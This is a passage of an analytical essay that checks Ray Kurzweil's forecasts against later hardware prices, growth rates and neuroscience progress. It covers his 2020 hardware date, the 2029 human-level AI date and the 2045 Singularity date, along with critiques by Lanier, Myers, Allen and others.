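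The K computer filled 864 racks with 88,128 processors, so its speed is little evidence about the forecast of a $1,000 brain. People sometimes confuse that forecast with the one for supercomputers. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that Kurzweil's hardware prediction for 2020 came true because Japan's later Fugaku supercomputer ran at 488 petaflops, nearly fifty times the brain figure, though Rathi adds that such hardware is not yet accessible. Kurzweil's 2020 date was for hardware costing $1,000. If any supercomputer counted, the K computer would have fulfilled the forecast nine years early.

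Kurzweil had also hoped to reach the 2020 date by borrowing idle computers over the Internet. In 2020, volunteers lent Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, enough computers to supply about 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. That is 240 times the brain figure, so he was right that the spare capacity existed, although other people had paid for the computers.

### Long and short numbers

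A graphics card is the obvious place to look for 10^16 calculations per second at a low price. Its chip does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which suits both video games and neural networks. It is already the kind of specialised chip that Kurzweil expected to bring his date forward.

Such a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The standard format uses 32, enough for about seven significant digits, but many AI programs work well with 16 or even 8. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less movement of data, so a chip can process more of them per second. Recent chips also have separate units for multiplying large tables of short numbers, the main operation in a neural network. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts prices at 32 bits, but notes that AI training typically uses lower precision and runs faster.

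*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on LessWrong, and the comments below it give speeds and prices for two popular graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, from 2022, cost $1,600 and performed about 83 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, 330 trillion at 16 bits and 661 trillion at 8 bits. AMD's RX 7600, from 2023, was slower but cost $270.

For late 2025, the research group Epoch AI has estimated what buyers got from the AI chips in data centres. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that chips with different formats can be compared. The average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 of these "bit-operations" per second, which is 1.75 × 10^11 operations at 8 bits. The table compares all these chips with the values from Kurzweil's formula:

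| Hardware | Length of numbers | Operations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 2022 | 32 bits | 5.2 × 10^13 | 5.0 × 10^15 | 98 times |
| RTX 4090, 2022 | 16 bits | 2.1 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^15 | 24 times |
| RTX 4090, 2022 | 8 bits | 4.1 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^15 | 12 times |
| RX 7600, 2023 | 32 bits | 8.0 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 135 times |
| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 8 bits | 1.8 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 630 times |
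| Google TPU v6e, late 2025 | 8 bits | 4.5 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 240 times |

These are peak speeds, and the prices leave out the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's formula also uses constant dollars, so correcting for inflation since 2005 would raise the results by roughly half to two-thirds, which is small compared with most of these gaps.

The forecast for 2020 therefore failed at all of these precisions. The formula gives 10^15.1 calculations per second for $1,000 in that year, and the RTX 4090, released two years later, offered a little over a third of that at 8 bits. Nvidia's headline speed for the card is twice as high, but it applies only when half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Even at that speed, the card offers less per $1,000 than the formula's value for 2020 before the correction for inflation, and far less than the 10^16 that Kurzweil expected by around then.

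How far the prediction missed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Reaching 10^16 operations per second in 2022 took 121 of these cards at 32 bits, for about $194,000, but only 15 at 8 bits, for about $24,000.

There is a good case for counting 8-bit calculations, since Kurzweil based his data from 2000 onwards on neural-network calculations. Eight bits also seem enough to store the strength of a synapse, which Bartol and colleagues measured at about 4.7 bits. But Moravec counted ordinary computer instructions, which can do many things besides multiplying tables of numbers. A brain program not built like a neural network could not use the card's fastest units, so the 8-bit speed is best treated as an upper limit.

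The average AI chip of late 2025 offers less arithmetic per dollar than the gaming card of 2022, partly because Nvidia receives most of the spending on AI chips and charges a relatively high margin. Google's chip does better in the table partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably pay more.

One commenter on the LessWrong post argues that scarcity has distorted prices, and that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, would already offer more than 10^15 operations per second for $1,000 if it sold at manufacturing cost. That figure is still well short of 10^16, and it uses a chip speed that assumes half the numbers are zero. Another commenter replies that manufacturing cost leaves out the research that keeps chips improving. He also notes that AMD earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023,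 so it had little room to sell its cards for less. High margins can therefore explain some of the shortfall for Nvidia's chips, but not for AMD's RX 7600.

### 11,200 times as much computing

Kurzweil's own numbers also show a shortfall. In his 2024 book, he writes that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. The chart beside this claim ends in 2023. His formula gives about 220,000-fold growth in computing per dollar between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times the improvement he reports.

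An 11,200-fold gain is about 13.5 doublings. Over 18 years, that is one doubling every 16 months, the same figure Kurzweil gives elsewhere in the book. In 2005, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he had put the doubling time at one year and falling. Doubling every 16 months instead of every year results in over four fewer doublings in 18 years.

The gap is wider if we compare the curve's level instead of its growth. In his 2024 TED talk, according to The Singju Post's transcript, Kurzweil put the last point on his chart, a Google computer, at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, about one-eightieth of what his formula gives for 2023. The formula was already too high in 2005. Dividing 130 billion by 11,200, the growth factor since then, gives about 12 million calculations per second per dollar, or 1.2 × 10^10 for $1,000, against the formula's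 5 × 10^10. Inflation accounts for some of this fourfold difference.

The Google computer is probably the TPU v5e, an AI chip that performs 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the LessWrong post. At the post's estimated price of $4,730, its speed per dollar is close to Kurzweil's figure. If this is the chip he used, his 11,200-fold gain compares a 2005 machine doing ordinary calculations with a 2023 machine doing much simpler ones, and the like-for-like improvement was smaller.

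The calculations may have become simpler still since then. In the same talk, Kurzweil mentions a new Nvidia chip that does half a trillion calculations per second, apparently per dollar again. He doesn't name the chip, but Epoch AI's data imply about 0.27 trillion per dollar for Nvidia's GB200 using only 4-bit numbers, and twice that if the chip skips half of them as zeros. The doubled figure would fit Kurzweil's well.

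### A straight line instead of a bend

Kurzweil no longer describes the growth as double exponential. In his 2024 book he calls the growth on his logarithmic chart "a roughly straight line". He said the same on Science Friday, and added that he had based most of his predictions on this chart.

The new chart shows a little acceleration. It starts in 1939, when a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second. From then until 2005, computing per dollar doubled about every 19 or 20 months on average, compared with every 16 months since. But shrinking by a few months in more than half a century is much slower than in the formula, where the doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2005 to 8 months in 2049.

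The LessWrong post defends the original curve. Its author adds the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's old chart and finds the trend essentially unbroken since 1900. He argues that a growth rate from the last few years reflects only one technology, such as the graphics chip, moving up its S-curve, and that a successor could return progress to the old path. By his rough estimate, computing would become ten times cheaper by 2030 under steady exponential growth and a thousand times cheaper under the accelerating curve.

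The argument about successors is Kurzweil's own, but the claim that the trend is unbroken is weak. His chart covers so many orders of magnitude that a point can fall below the line by a factor of 100 and still look close to it. The RX 7600 falls below the formula's prediction by a factor of 135.

A former chip designer offers a better test in the comments, using a list of the cheapest systems of their time. Computing per dollar improved more than a hundredfold in the six years to 2003. The next hundredfold took nine years, until 2012, and the one after that took eleven, ending with the RX 7600. These intervals imply doubling times of about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. These estimates rest on only a few machines, but if growth had kept accelerating, each interval should have been shorter than the one before.

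Epoch AI's latest estimate agrees with the slower rate. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so a single bargain has little effect. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's 2016 P100, which also works out to roughly 1.7 years per doubling. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found doubling times of 2.07 years for graphics chips used in machine learning and 2.46 years for graphics chips in general.

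Short periods can mislead in either direction. Performance per dollar hardly improved from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then grew by about one doubling a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who looked only at those last eighteen months would think Kurzweil's old rate had returned.

If Kurzweil's chart continues from its last point at one doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2031 or 2032. If we start instead from the average AI chip of late 2025, measured at 8-bit precision, and use Epoch AI's doubling time, the date is about 2036. Kurzweil predicted 2020, so he is likely to be 11 to 16 years early. Extending Nordhaus's growth rate for 1995–2006 also gives about 2031, so a plain exponential would have given Kurzweil a better forecast than his double exponential.

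### The delay from a wrong brain figure

Kurzweil thought none of his dates depended on an accurate brain figure, and in chapter 3 he writes that the prediction of the Singularity "does not depend on the precision of these calculations". If the figure were a thousand times too low, he says, the Singularity would come only about 8 years later. The delay would be about 15 years if the figure were a million times too low, and about 21 years if it were a billion times too low.

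Kurzweil explains the first number, eight years, in a note. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year, but he shortens this to eight because the doubling time is falling. His formula gives slightly longer delays for the $1,000 brain. Under the formula, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in late 2022 and 10^19 in mid-2031, 8.6 years later. For the Singularity, the formula gives shorter delays than he does, about 6, 12 and 18 years, because growth is faster by the 2040s. His numbers lie between the two sets of delays, so he made no serious arithmetic mistake.

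With steady growth, the calculation is simple:

delay = doubling time × log₂(error)

A thousandfold error is about 10 doublings, a millionfold error 20 and a billionfold error 30. The table gives the years each error would add to the arrival of the $1,000 brain, at the growth rates observed since 2005. The range in the last column comes from Epoch AI's uncertainty.

| Brain figure too low by a factor of | Kurzweil's claim | His formula | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 1.7 years |
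|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 3.0 | 4 | 6 (5–8) |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8.6 | 13 | 17 (14–23) |
| 100,000 | – | 13.9 | 22 | 28 (23–38) |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 16.4 | 27 | 34 (28–46) |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21 | 23.5 | 40 | 51 (42–69) |

Part of Kurzweil's argument still holds. If computing grows exponentially, even a huge error in the brain figure delays the date by years or decades, because each doubling halves the remaining shortfall. Changing the figure by a factor of ten moves the date when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing by only about four to six years.

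However, large errors cause such small delays only because Kurzweil assumes that growth keeps accelerating. In his formula, the first factor of a thousand takes 8.6 years, the next 7.8 and the one after that 7.1. With steady growth, each would take the same time. At his old rate of one doubling a year, a billionfold error would delay the date by 30 years instead of 21. The slower rate since 2005 raises the delay to 40 or 50 years, at least as long as the whole period from his book to 2045.

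The errors people argue about are in the middle of the table. Kurzweil's upper bound for simulating each neuron, 10^19 calculations per second, is a thousand times his brain figure. If a machine needed that much detail to think like a person, a $1,000 computer would match the brain 13 to 17 years later. Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 is 100,000 times Kurzweil's brain figure and would add 22 to 28 years.

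All these delays also assume that growth continues until a $1,000 computer matches the brain. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. If such limits stopped progress at a thousand times today's level, and the brain figure were a million times too low, a $1,000 computer would never match the brain.

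If the brain figure is too low, a buyer with more than $1,000 can buy more chips instead of waiting for prices to fall. At the average price of AI chips in late 2025, 10^16 operations per second with 8-bit numbers cost about $57,000. The neuron-level figure of 10^19 would cost $57 million, which a large company could afford today. Dettmers's 10^21 would cost $5.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what the world spent on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data in the last quarter of 2025. Connecting and powering that many chips would add a lot to the cost, but even a very large error in the brain figure would not necessarily delay the first brain-scale machine by decades.

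### If 10^14 is enough

The same arithmetic helps Kurzweil if his brain figure was too high. His 2012 estimate for the neocortex was 10^14, a hundredth of the earlier figure. At one doubling every 16 months, hardware would reach the lower figure almost nine years sooner, a difference slightly larger than its delay against his forecast. The last point on his 2024 chart, at 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, is just above the lower figure. By that estimate, $1,000 could buy enough computing to match the brain by 2023, the year in which his original formula reached 10^16.

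The RX 7600 came close to 10^14 even at 32 bits, and the RTX 4090 offered four times as much at 8 bits. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough. With that figure, the date on Kurzweil's chart would be about 2027.

This defence of the date is legitimate because Kurzweil published the lower estimate in 2012, long before anyone could check the price curve against 2020 prices. But the defence depends on his theory of the neocortex, and a buyer would also need enough memory.

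A lower brain estimate would not have corrected Kurzweil's forecast of computing prices. If he had used 10^14 calculations per second in 2005, his formula would have predicted brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 in 2016 or 2017, and the hardware would still have been about six years late.

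## From brain-scale hardware to human-level AI in 2029

A computer that performs 10^16 calculations per second still needs software to reproduce the brain's functions, and Kurzweil expected that software to take about ten years longer than the hardware. He states this lag in one sentence of chapter 3 and leaves the reasons to chapter 4, which is about reverse engineering the brain. By reverse engineering he means working out from scans and experiments how each brain region does its job, so that engineers can write programs that do the same.

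Kurzweil's case rests mostly on growth in brain research. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of it, the resolution of brain scans and the size of the databases of scans and models both double about once a year. Kurzweil also argues that the task is of manageable size, because the human genome contains the brain's design and, by his estimate, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

Kurzweil didn't think AI had to copy the brain. In a 2005 interview quoted by Econlib (2005), he said understanding the brain's methods would "expand the toolkit of techniques" for building intelligent machines.

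### How old the 2029 date is

Kurzweil settled on 2029 before he published his estimates from brain regions. In his 2024 book, he traces the prediction to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and repeats it. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), he expected brain-scale hardware for $1,000 by 2020 and the software by "around 2030". In the dialogue *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he wrote that machines would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century.

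The hardware date in Kurzweil's 1999 book came from his older brain estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which was based on counting synapses. He started with $2,000 worth of neural-network chips in 1997, which could update about 2 billion connections per second. Doubling that rate every year gives 1.7 × 10^16 per second in 2020, close to his estimate for the brain.

In 2005 Kurzweil switched to estimates based on brain regions and halved his figure for the brain, but he kept both dates. He also kept 2029 after he lowered the estimate again in 2012 and after computing prices fell more slowly than he had predicted, and he has bet on that date. If he were calculating it from the brain figure, these changes should have moved it.

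The software lag may have a similar history, since by 2001 he already held both of the dates that it connects.

Kurzweil can still use the brain figure to defend the date, by showing that hardware would be ready in time. By his formula, $1,000 buys about 10^18 cps in 2029, so the figure could be a hundred times too low without causing a delay. If Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 is right, $1,000 would not buy enough computing power until about 2037. The figure is a reply to the objection that computers will be too slow, but it has no bearing on how long the software will take, which most of Kurzweil's critics have questioned.

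### Lanier on software that does not keep up

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, doubts that faster computers will bring better programs in *One Half a Manifesto*, a 2000 essay for the website Edge. He calls it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers hardly write better software as computers get faster. He objects to inferring a quality, such as intelligence, from a quantity, such as calculations per dollar.

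One of Lanier's reasons is that making a problem twice as large usually makes it take much more than twice as long to solve. If the work grows with the square of the amount of data, for example, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 32 times as much data in the same time. Lanier's own example is a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It had taken about an hour ten years earlier, but it had to run overnight on a far better laptop with far more files.

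Lanier's other main reason is what he calls brittleness. A small mistake can stop a whole program, and large programs accumulate old code that new code must fit exactly. He also doubts that software could overcome this problem by evolving. In the examples he knows, the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for instance, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

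Kurzweil replied that software was improving too. In 1985, $5,000 bought speech recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary that needed three hours of training and required the speaker to pause between words. In 2001, $50 bought software with a 100,000-word vocabulary that needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. Some of this gain must have come from faster computers, so the comparison doesn't show how much was due to better software.

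Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. He said that three or four people could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If "a few months" means three, that is roughly a 14-fold gain, while doubling every six years would give an 18-fold gain over 25 years. The estimate therefore fits one person's experience.

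This rate is far too slow for the forecast. Programmers would become about 28 times as productive from 2001 to 2030, while computing power that doubles every year would grow 500-million-fold. Over the ten-year software lag, productivity would only triple. Kurzweil has therefore conceded much of Lanier's point about ordinary programming, and he needs some other source for the software of intelligence.

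He names two. Engineers can study the brain as a working example, and they can use "self-organizing" methods that learn from examples, such as neural networks. He argues that such systems can become more complex without becoming brittle. This is the best part of his reply, because Lanier's complaints are mostly about handwritten code. Self-organizing methods are also closer than brain scanning to how AI later developed.

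### What the size of the genome limits

If the software of intelligence needed trillions of lines of code, nobody could write it by 2029. Kurzweil uses the genome to argue that it needs far fewer. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a version of the calculation from 2010:

1. The genome has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits, so the total is six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by Kurzweil's rounding.
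2. Removing repetition and compressing the rest leaves about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain, which makes 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes per line, this is a million lines of code.

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the whole genome held 23 million bytes of useful information, and in 2010 he estimated almost the same amount for the brain alone. The change hardly matters, because even 100 million bytes would be a modest size for a large piece of software. In a blog post quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he concluded that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

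Myers calls the premise false because, in his view, the genome contains a set of molecular tools, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells use these tools while responding to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein active in the brain. Its sequence is short, but biologists needed experiments on how it works with several other proteins to understand what it does. Deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating the brain's entire development.

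Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed reverse engineering the brain from the genome. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, quotes his explanation that the genome shows only how complex the brain's design can be. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that the two men agree that the genome can't be used to reverse engineer the brain. They still disagree about whether it limits the brain's complexity.

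Myers says it doesn't, and compares the genome to an Intel processor, whose transistor count doesn't indicate the size of Microsoft Word or of the games that run on it. But programmers wrote that software separately from the chip, so the comparison works only for what reaches the brain from outside the genome.

The egg cell and the womb matter a great deal before birth, but they probably add little detailed information about how to wire a brain. If a short set of instructions reliably produces a complicated object, the instructions and a description of how they are carried out together form a short description of the object. Kurzweil seems to be right on this narrow point, at least about a newborn's brain.

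The limit helps his forecast much less than he suggests, partly because a computer would have to simulate the chemistry that happens naturally in a cell. The laws of physics take little space to write down, but simulating the growth of a brain molecule by molecule would take vastly more than 10^16 calculations per second. A program that is both short and fast must replace the chemistry with something simpler, and someone has to find out what can replace it. Myers was too pessimistic about predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, which he listed as an unsolved first step. Ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely solved it. But knowing a protein's shape still leaves much unknown about what it does in a growing brain.

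A short program can also be very hard to discover. The 6502 chip that Jonas and Kording could not explain has only a few thousand transistors. Even if engineers had to write only a million lines of code, they could still need a long time to work out what to write.

Most of what an adult brain contains comes from experience. Twenty-five million bytes are 2 × 10^8 bits, while Kurzweil's figure for a person's functional memory is 10^13 bits, 50,000 times as much. Myers compares pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex, to snowflakes because they share a general form but differ in detail. He says that these differences matter and that the genome doesn't specify them.

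Kurzweil accepts that learning adds most of the information, and replies that AI systems can learn too. That is a good answer, but it means the genome argument shows at best that the learning program could be small, and the machine would still have to learn the rest.

### Scanning a brain without understanding it

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, criticised Kurzweil's case in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). He objected that Kurzweil gives no proof that an AI singularity is coming. He also argued that even a successful scan of a brain into a computer would not tell us how human intelligence works. His third objection, that machines could not keep increasing their abilities without limit, concerns what happens after 2029. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in the same journal in 2007, and Proulx (2007) summarises the exchange.

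Goertzel agreed that Kurzweil was too confident, and wanted his dates to have confidence intervals. But he took the forecast seriously and thought people might build human-level AI within his own lifetime. According to Proulx, Goertzel describes Kurzweil's route as scanning brains, building working emulations of them, and then studying the emulations to design other intelligent systems. On that route, people could copy the brain before they understood it.

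This would be a real advantage, because researchers could record every neuron in an emulation, repeat an experiment exactly and switch off any part. The 6502 study suggests that such access may not be enough for understanding, since the researchers had all of it. Still, a working brain emulation would already be a machine with human intelligence, even if nobody understood it.

Functional simulation requires knowing what each brain region does. Copying a brain before understanding it would instead take the much greater computing power that Kurzweil estimates for neuron-level simulation, so he can't answer McDermott's objection this way and keep his original hardware estimate. He doesn't try to, and in 2011 he denied that he proposed to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding its functions.

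Goertzel preferred a route that does not depend on brain scans. He suggested putting learning programs into virtual worlds such as Second Life, for example as talking parrots that would learn language from thousands of human visitors. He thought this could work before anyone emulated a full human brain. Kurzweil had also written in 2001 that reverse engineering the brain was not the only route to human-level AI. The more weight one gives to other routes, the less the date depends on a lag based on neuroscience.

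### Growth without a starting point

Predicting a date from exponential growth requires a starting point, a growth rate and an endpoint. In his second post, Myers complains that Kurzweil provides none of these for knowledge of the brain. He writes that a penny in the bank grows exponentially, but that doesn't mean it will become a million dollars in 20 years. Even a penny that doubled every year would be worth only about $10,500 by then, and reaching a million would take a doubling every nine months.

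Kurzweil's favourite precedent is the effort to read the human genome. In *One Half of an Argument* he recalls that biochemists in the mid-1980s had needed a year to read one ten-thousandth of it, and that many thought a 15-year goal for the rest was absurd. Doubling capacity every year was enough to meet the goal, because a ten-thousandfold increase takes only about 13 doublings. But researchers knew roughly how many letters the genome had and what counted as reading one, while nobody has a similar count of the facts that make up an understanding of the brain.

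The nearest thing Kurzweil offers is a count of brain regions. He says the brain has several hundred, and in 2001 he expected detailed models of all of them within thirty years. By then Lloyd Watts had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and in chapter 9 of the 2005 book Kurzweil refers to effective models of several dozen. If there are 300 regions, going from a dozen to all of them in thirty years takes fewer than five doublings, or one doubling every six or seven years.

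Kurzweil did have a baseline, so Myers is not quite right to say he had none, but it was a poor one because it treats all brain regions as equally difficult and doesn't define when a model is finished. A dozen successes in the best-understood regions are weak evidence about the regions people use to plan or to understand a sentence.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves went further in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They argued that knowledge of the brain does not grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three possible ways of getting the software in their argument: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none was likely to succeed by 2045, let alone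 by 2029.

They give two reasons for slow progress in neuroscience. The first is that important discoveries, such as long-term potentiation (the lasting increase in a synapse's strength after repeated use), come at irregular times. The second is a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress as they learn more about a natural system. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, finds the idea convincing and sees the same thing in cancer research and macroeconomics. A reader of his blog objects that complexity sometimes falls, as when Newton simplified the study of motion.

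They think duplicating the brain does not avoid the brake. They use an analogy that also appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*: a complete anatomical diagram of a bird is not enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer also needs to know how the parts work together. Their objection is close to McDermott's, but it applies even to making the copy.

Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appears not to have read the 2005 book and cites only an essay from 2001. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that mostly sides with Allen, quotes the main points of the reply. Kurzweil answers the charge that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics, which also describe the total effect of many unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the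 pressure of the gas is highly predictable. He says the overall trend in technology is likewise regular, even though single inventions are unpredictable.

The comparison with gas pressure is reasonable for computer prices, which result from the work of many engineers and firms, but it is less convincing for neuroscience. Gas pressure is steady because it averages the motion of an enormous number of molecules, none of which matters by itself. A few insights may matter a great deal to understanding the brain, and later ones may depend on earlier ones.

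Kurzweil's other reply addresses Allen and Greaves's claim that evolution and environmental factors have individually refined every circuit in the brain. He says this is impossible because the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, and the genome has room for only tens of millions. He concludes that the brain's design must be repetitive, and describes the cortex as about a billion copies of one kind of pattern recogniser. His 2012 book lowers the number to 300 million. The science writer Matt Ridley found that book's version of the argument persuasive.

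The genome argument is persuasive against the idea that evolution designed each circuit separately. But Allen and Greaves also mentioned the environment, and the genome doesn't limit what a brain takes in from its surroundings. Repetition in the cortex doesn't remove the complexity brake either. If the cortex consists of 300 million similar units, scientists still need to understand one unit and the rules for connecting them. That may be much easier than understanding 300 million different things, but it may also be where the difficulty lies.

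Neither side measured how fast knowledge of the brain was growing. AI Impacts finds the claims of Allen and Greaves too qualitative to show that progress would miss a particular date, and Kurzweil's claims are also too qualitative to show that it would arrive in time. The brake and the exponential could both be real, since each discovery might take more work than the last while the number of researchers and the quality of their instruments also grow. The date would then depend on whether the work required or the capacity to do it grows faster.

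### Brain models twenty years later

Kurzweil gave several deadlines for understanding the brain. In chapter 1 of the 2005 book, he predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The deadline he gave in 2001 for models of all the brain's regions falls in 2031. In the 2010 reply that Myers quotes, he said people would understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades. Only the first of these dates has passed, but neuroscience is far behind the pace needed to meet any of them.

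The resolution of brain scans has not doubled every year. A typical research scan of a living brain in 2005 divided it into cubes about a millimetre wide. Doubling every year for twenty years would have split each cube into a million smaller ones about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, roughly the size of a neuron's cell body. In 2024 a French team published images from the most powerful MRI scanner built for people. Each image element measured 0.2 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre, one twenty-fifth the volume of a 2005 cube. Kurzweil also counted resolution in time, but faster scanning does not come close to making up the difference. He also expected microscopic robots to scan the brain from inside its blood vessels in the 2020s, and nobody has built them.

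Electron microscopes have done much better with dead tissue. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. The worm map of 1986 had 302, so the number of neurons mapped rose 460-fold in 38 years, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a map of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would be ready shortly after 2100. If the number doubled every year instead, it would take about two decades. Two maps are too few to establish a reliable trend, and better automation could speed up the work. But the MICrONS project's 2025 map of part of a mouse's visual cortex covered only a cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

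Kurzweil was partly right that models follow quickly once the data exist. Researchers used the fly map to build a simple simulation of the fly's brain, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. The simulation is useful, but it falls well short of reproducing everything a fly does. The wait for a model can also be long. When Carlsmith wrote, the worm's map was 34 years old, and there was still no faithful simulation of the animal.

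Other optimists missed their dates too. A commenter on Myers's 2010 post cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who thought it was possible to simulate a whole human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and ended without such a simulation.

Kurzweil's 2010 prediction may never clearly fail, because he promised only the "basic principles". Skepticblog noted at the time that this kind of wording is vague enough to let him claim success at any point. But his argument for 2029 requires programs that together do the work of several hundred brain regions. Those programs do not exist, and reverse engineering the brain is very unlikely to produce them in three years. Machines could still reach human-level AI by 2029 in another way, but Kurzweil's ten-year lag was an estimate for reverse engineering.

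## From one brain to the 2045 Singularity

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI hardly depends on the brain figure, but he calculates his date for the Singularity directly from it. In chapter 3 he compares the computers that the world makes in one year with all human brains together. The comparison comes down to one fraction:

ratio = (yearly spending ÷ $1,000) × (cps per $1,000) ÷ (number of people × cps per brain)

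Humanity's total is 10^26 cps, and spending of $10^12 a year pays for a billion purchases of $1,000 in both the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. Only the computing that $1,000 buys changes:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 cps. A billion purchases make 10^26 cps, so the ratio is 1.
- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 cps. A billion purchases make 10^35 cps, so the ratio is a billion.

Kurzweil doesn't think a ratio of 1 is profound enough yet, which is odd because he also argues that machines with the same capacity as people would already be more powerful. He says they would combine human pattern recognition with accurate memory, share skills instantly and always run at full capacity. AI Impacts objects that having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall. It suggests that a billionfold ratio makes more sense as an upper bound, meaning that something disruptive should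 already have happened by then.

The factor of a billion seems to be a by-product of the units. A trillion dollars buys a billion computers at $1,000 each, so together they are a billion times as powerful as all human brains exactly when one of them matches all human brains. In 2001, Kurzweil had dated that milestone to 2049. If he had measured computing per $10,000, the factor would have been a hundred million when one $10,000 computer matched all human brains.

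The date depends heavily on this choice. With $10^12 a year, Kurzweil's price formula gives a ratio of 1 at the end of 2025, a thousand in 2034, a million in 2041 and a billion in 2048. He also mentions an expansion by a factor of trillions, but the formula doesn't reach even one trillion until 2055.

### The chapter and the appendix disagree

The 2005 book contains several forecasts of what $1,000 will buy:

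| Part of the book | Around 2030 | When $1,000 buys 10^26 cps |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3, dating the Singularity | 10^17 cps, or 10^20 with specialised chips and idle computers | mid-2040s |
| Chapter 3, summary of the hardware forecast | 10^19 cps | by 2050 |
| Appendix | 10^18.4 cps | 2049 |

The appendix formula gives only 10^24.4 cps for $1,000 in 2045, which makes the ratio about 24 million, a fortieth of the ratio Kurzweil claims for the mid-2040s.

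The lower figure for the early 2030s is also hard to reconcile with the rest. Going from 10^17 cps in 2031 to 10^26 in 2045 requires 30 doublings in 14 years, or one every five to six months. The formula gives a doubling time of about ten months in 2031 and eight in 2045. Kurzweil's chart reaches 10^16 cps in 2025, so growth would have to slow to a doubling every 22 months until 2031 and then become about four times as fast.

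Starting from 10^20 cps makes the growth more plausible, because it requires 20 doublings in 14 years, or one every eight months. But machine capacity is then already a thousand times that of all human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil gives the whole range, 10^26 to 10^29 cps a year, and calls it roughly equal to the capacity of all human brains.

The higher figure includes one-time gains from specialised chips and borrowed computers, so the mid-2040s figure should too. A 40-fold gain would be enough to raise the formula's 10^24.4 to 10^26. Kurzweil expects a thousandfold gain from specialised chips, although the formula may already include some of it.

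Spending could also make up most of the gap. Chapter 3 puts the world's spending on computing in 2005 at more than $100 billion, while *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts it at about $1 trillion. If the higher figure is right, growth of 6% a year would bring spending to $10 trillion by 2045, and the formula would reach a billionfold ratio in 2046.

These inconsistencies are careless, but they move the date by only about four years. In the formula, computing per dollar nearly triples every year by the 2040s, so it grows by a factor of 40 in about that time.

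### With a brain figure of 10^14 or 10^19

A higher brain figure makes humanity's total larger and the ratio smaller. The table uses Kurzweil's lower estimate from 2012 and his upper bound for neuron-level simulation:

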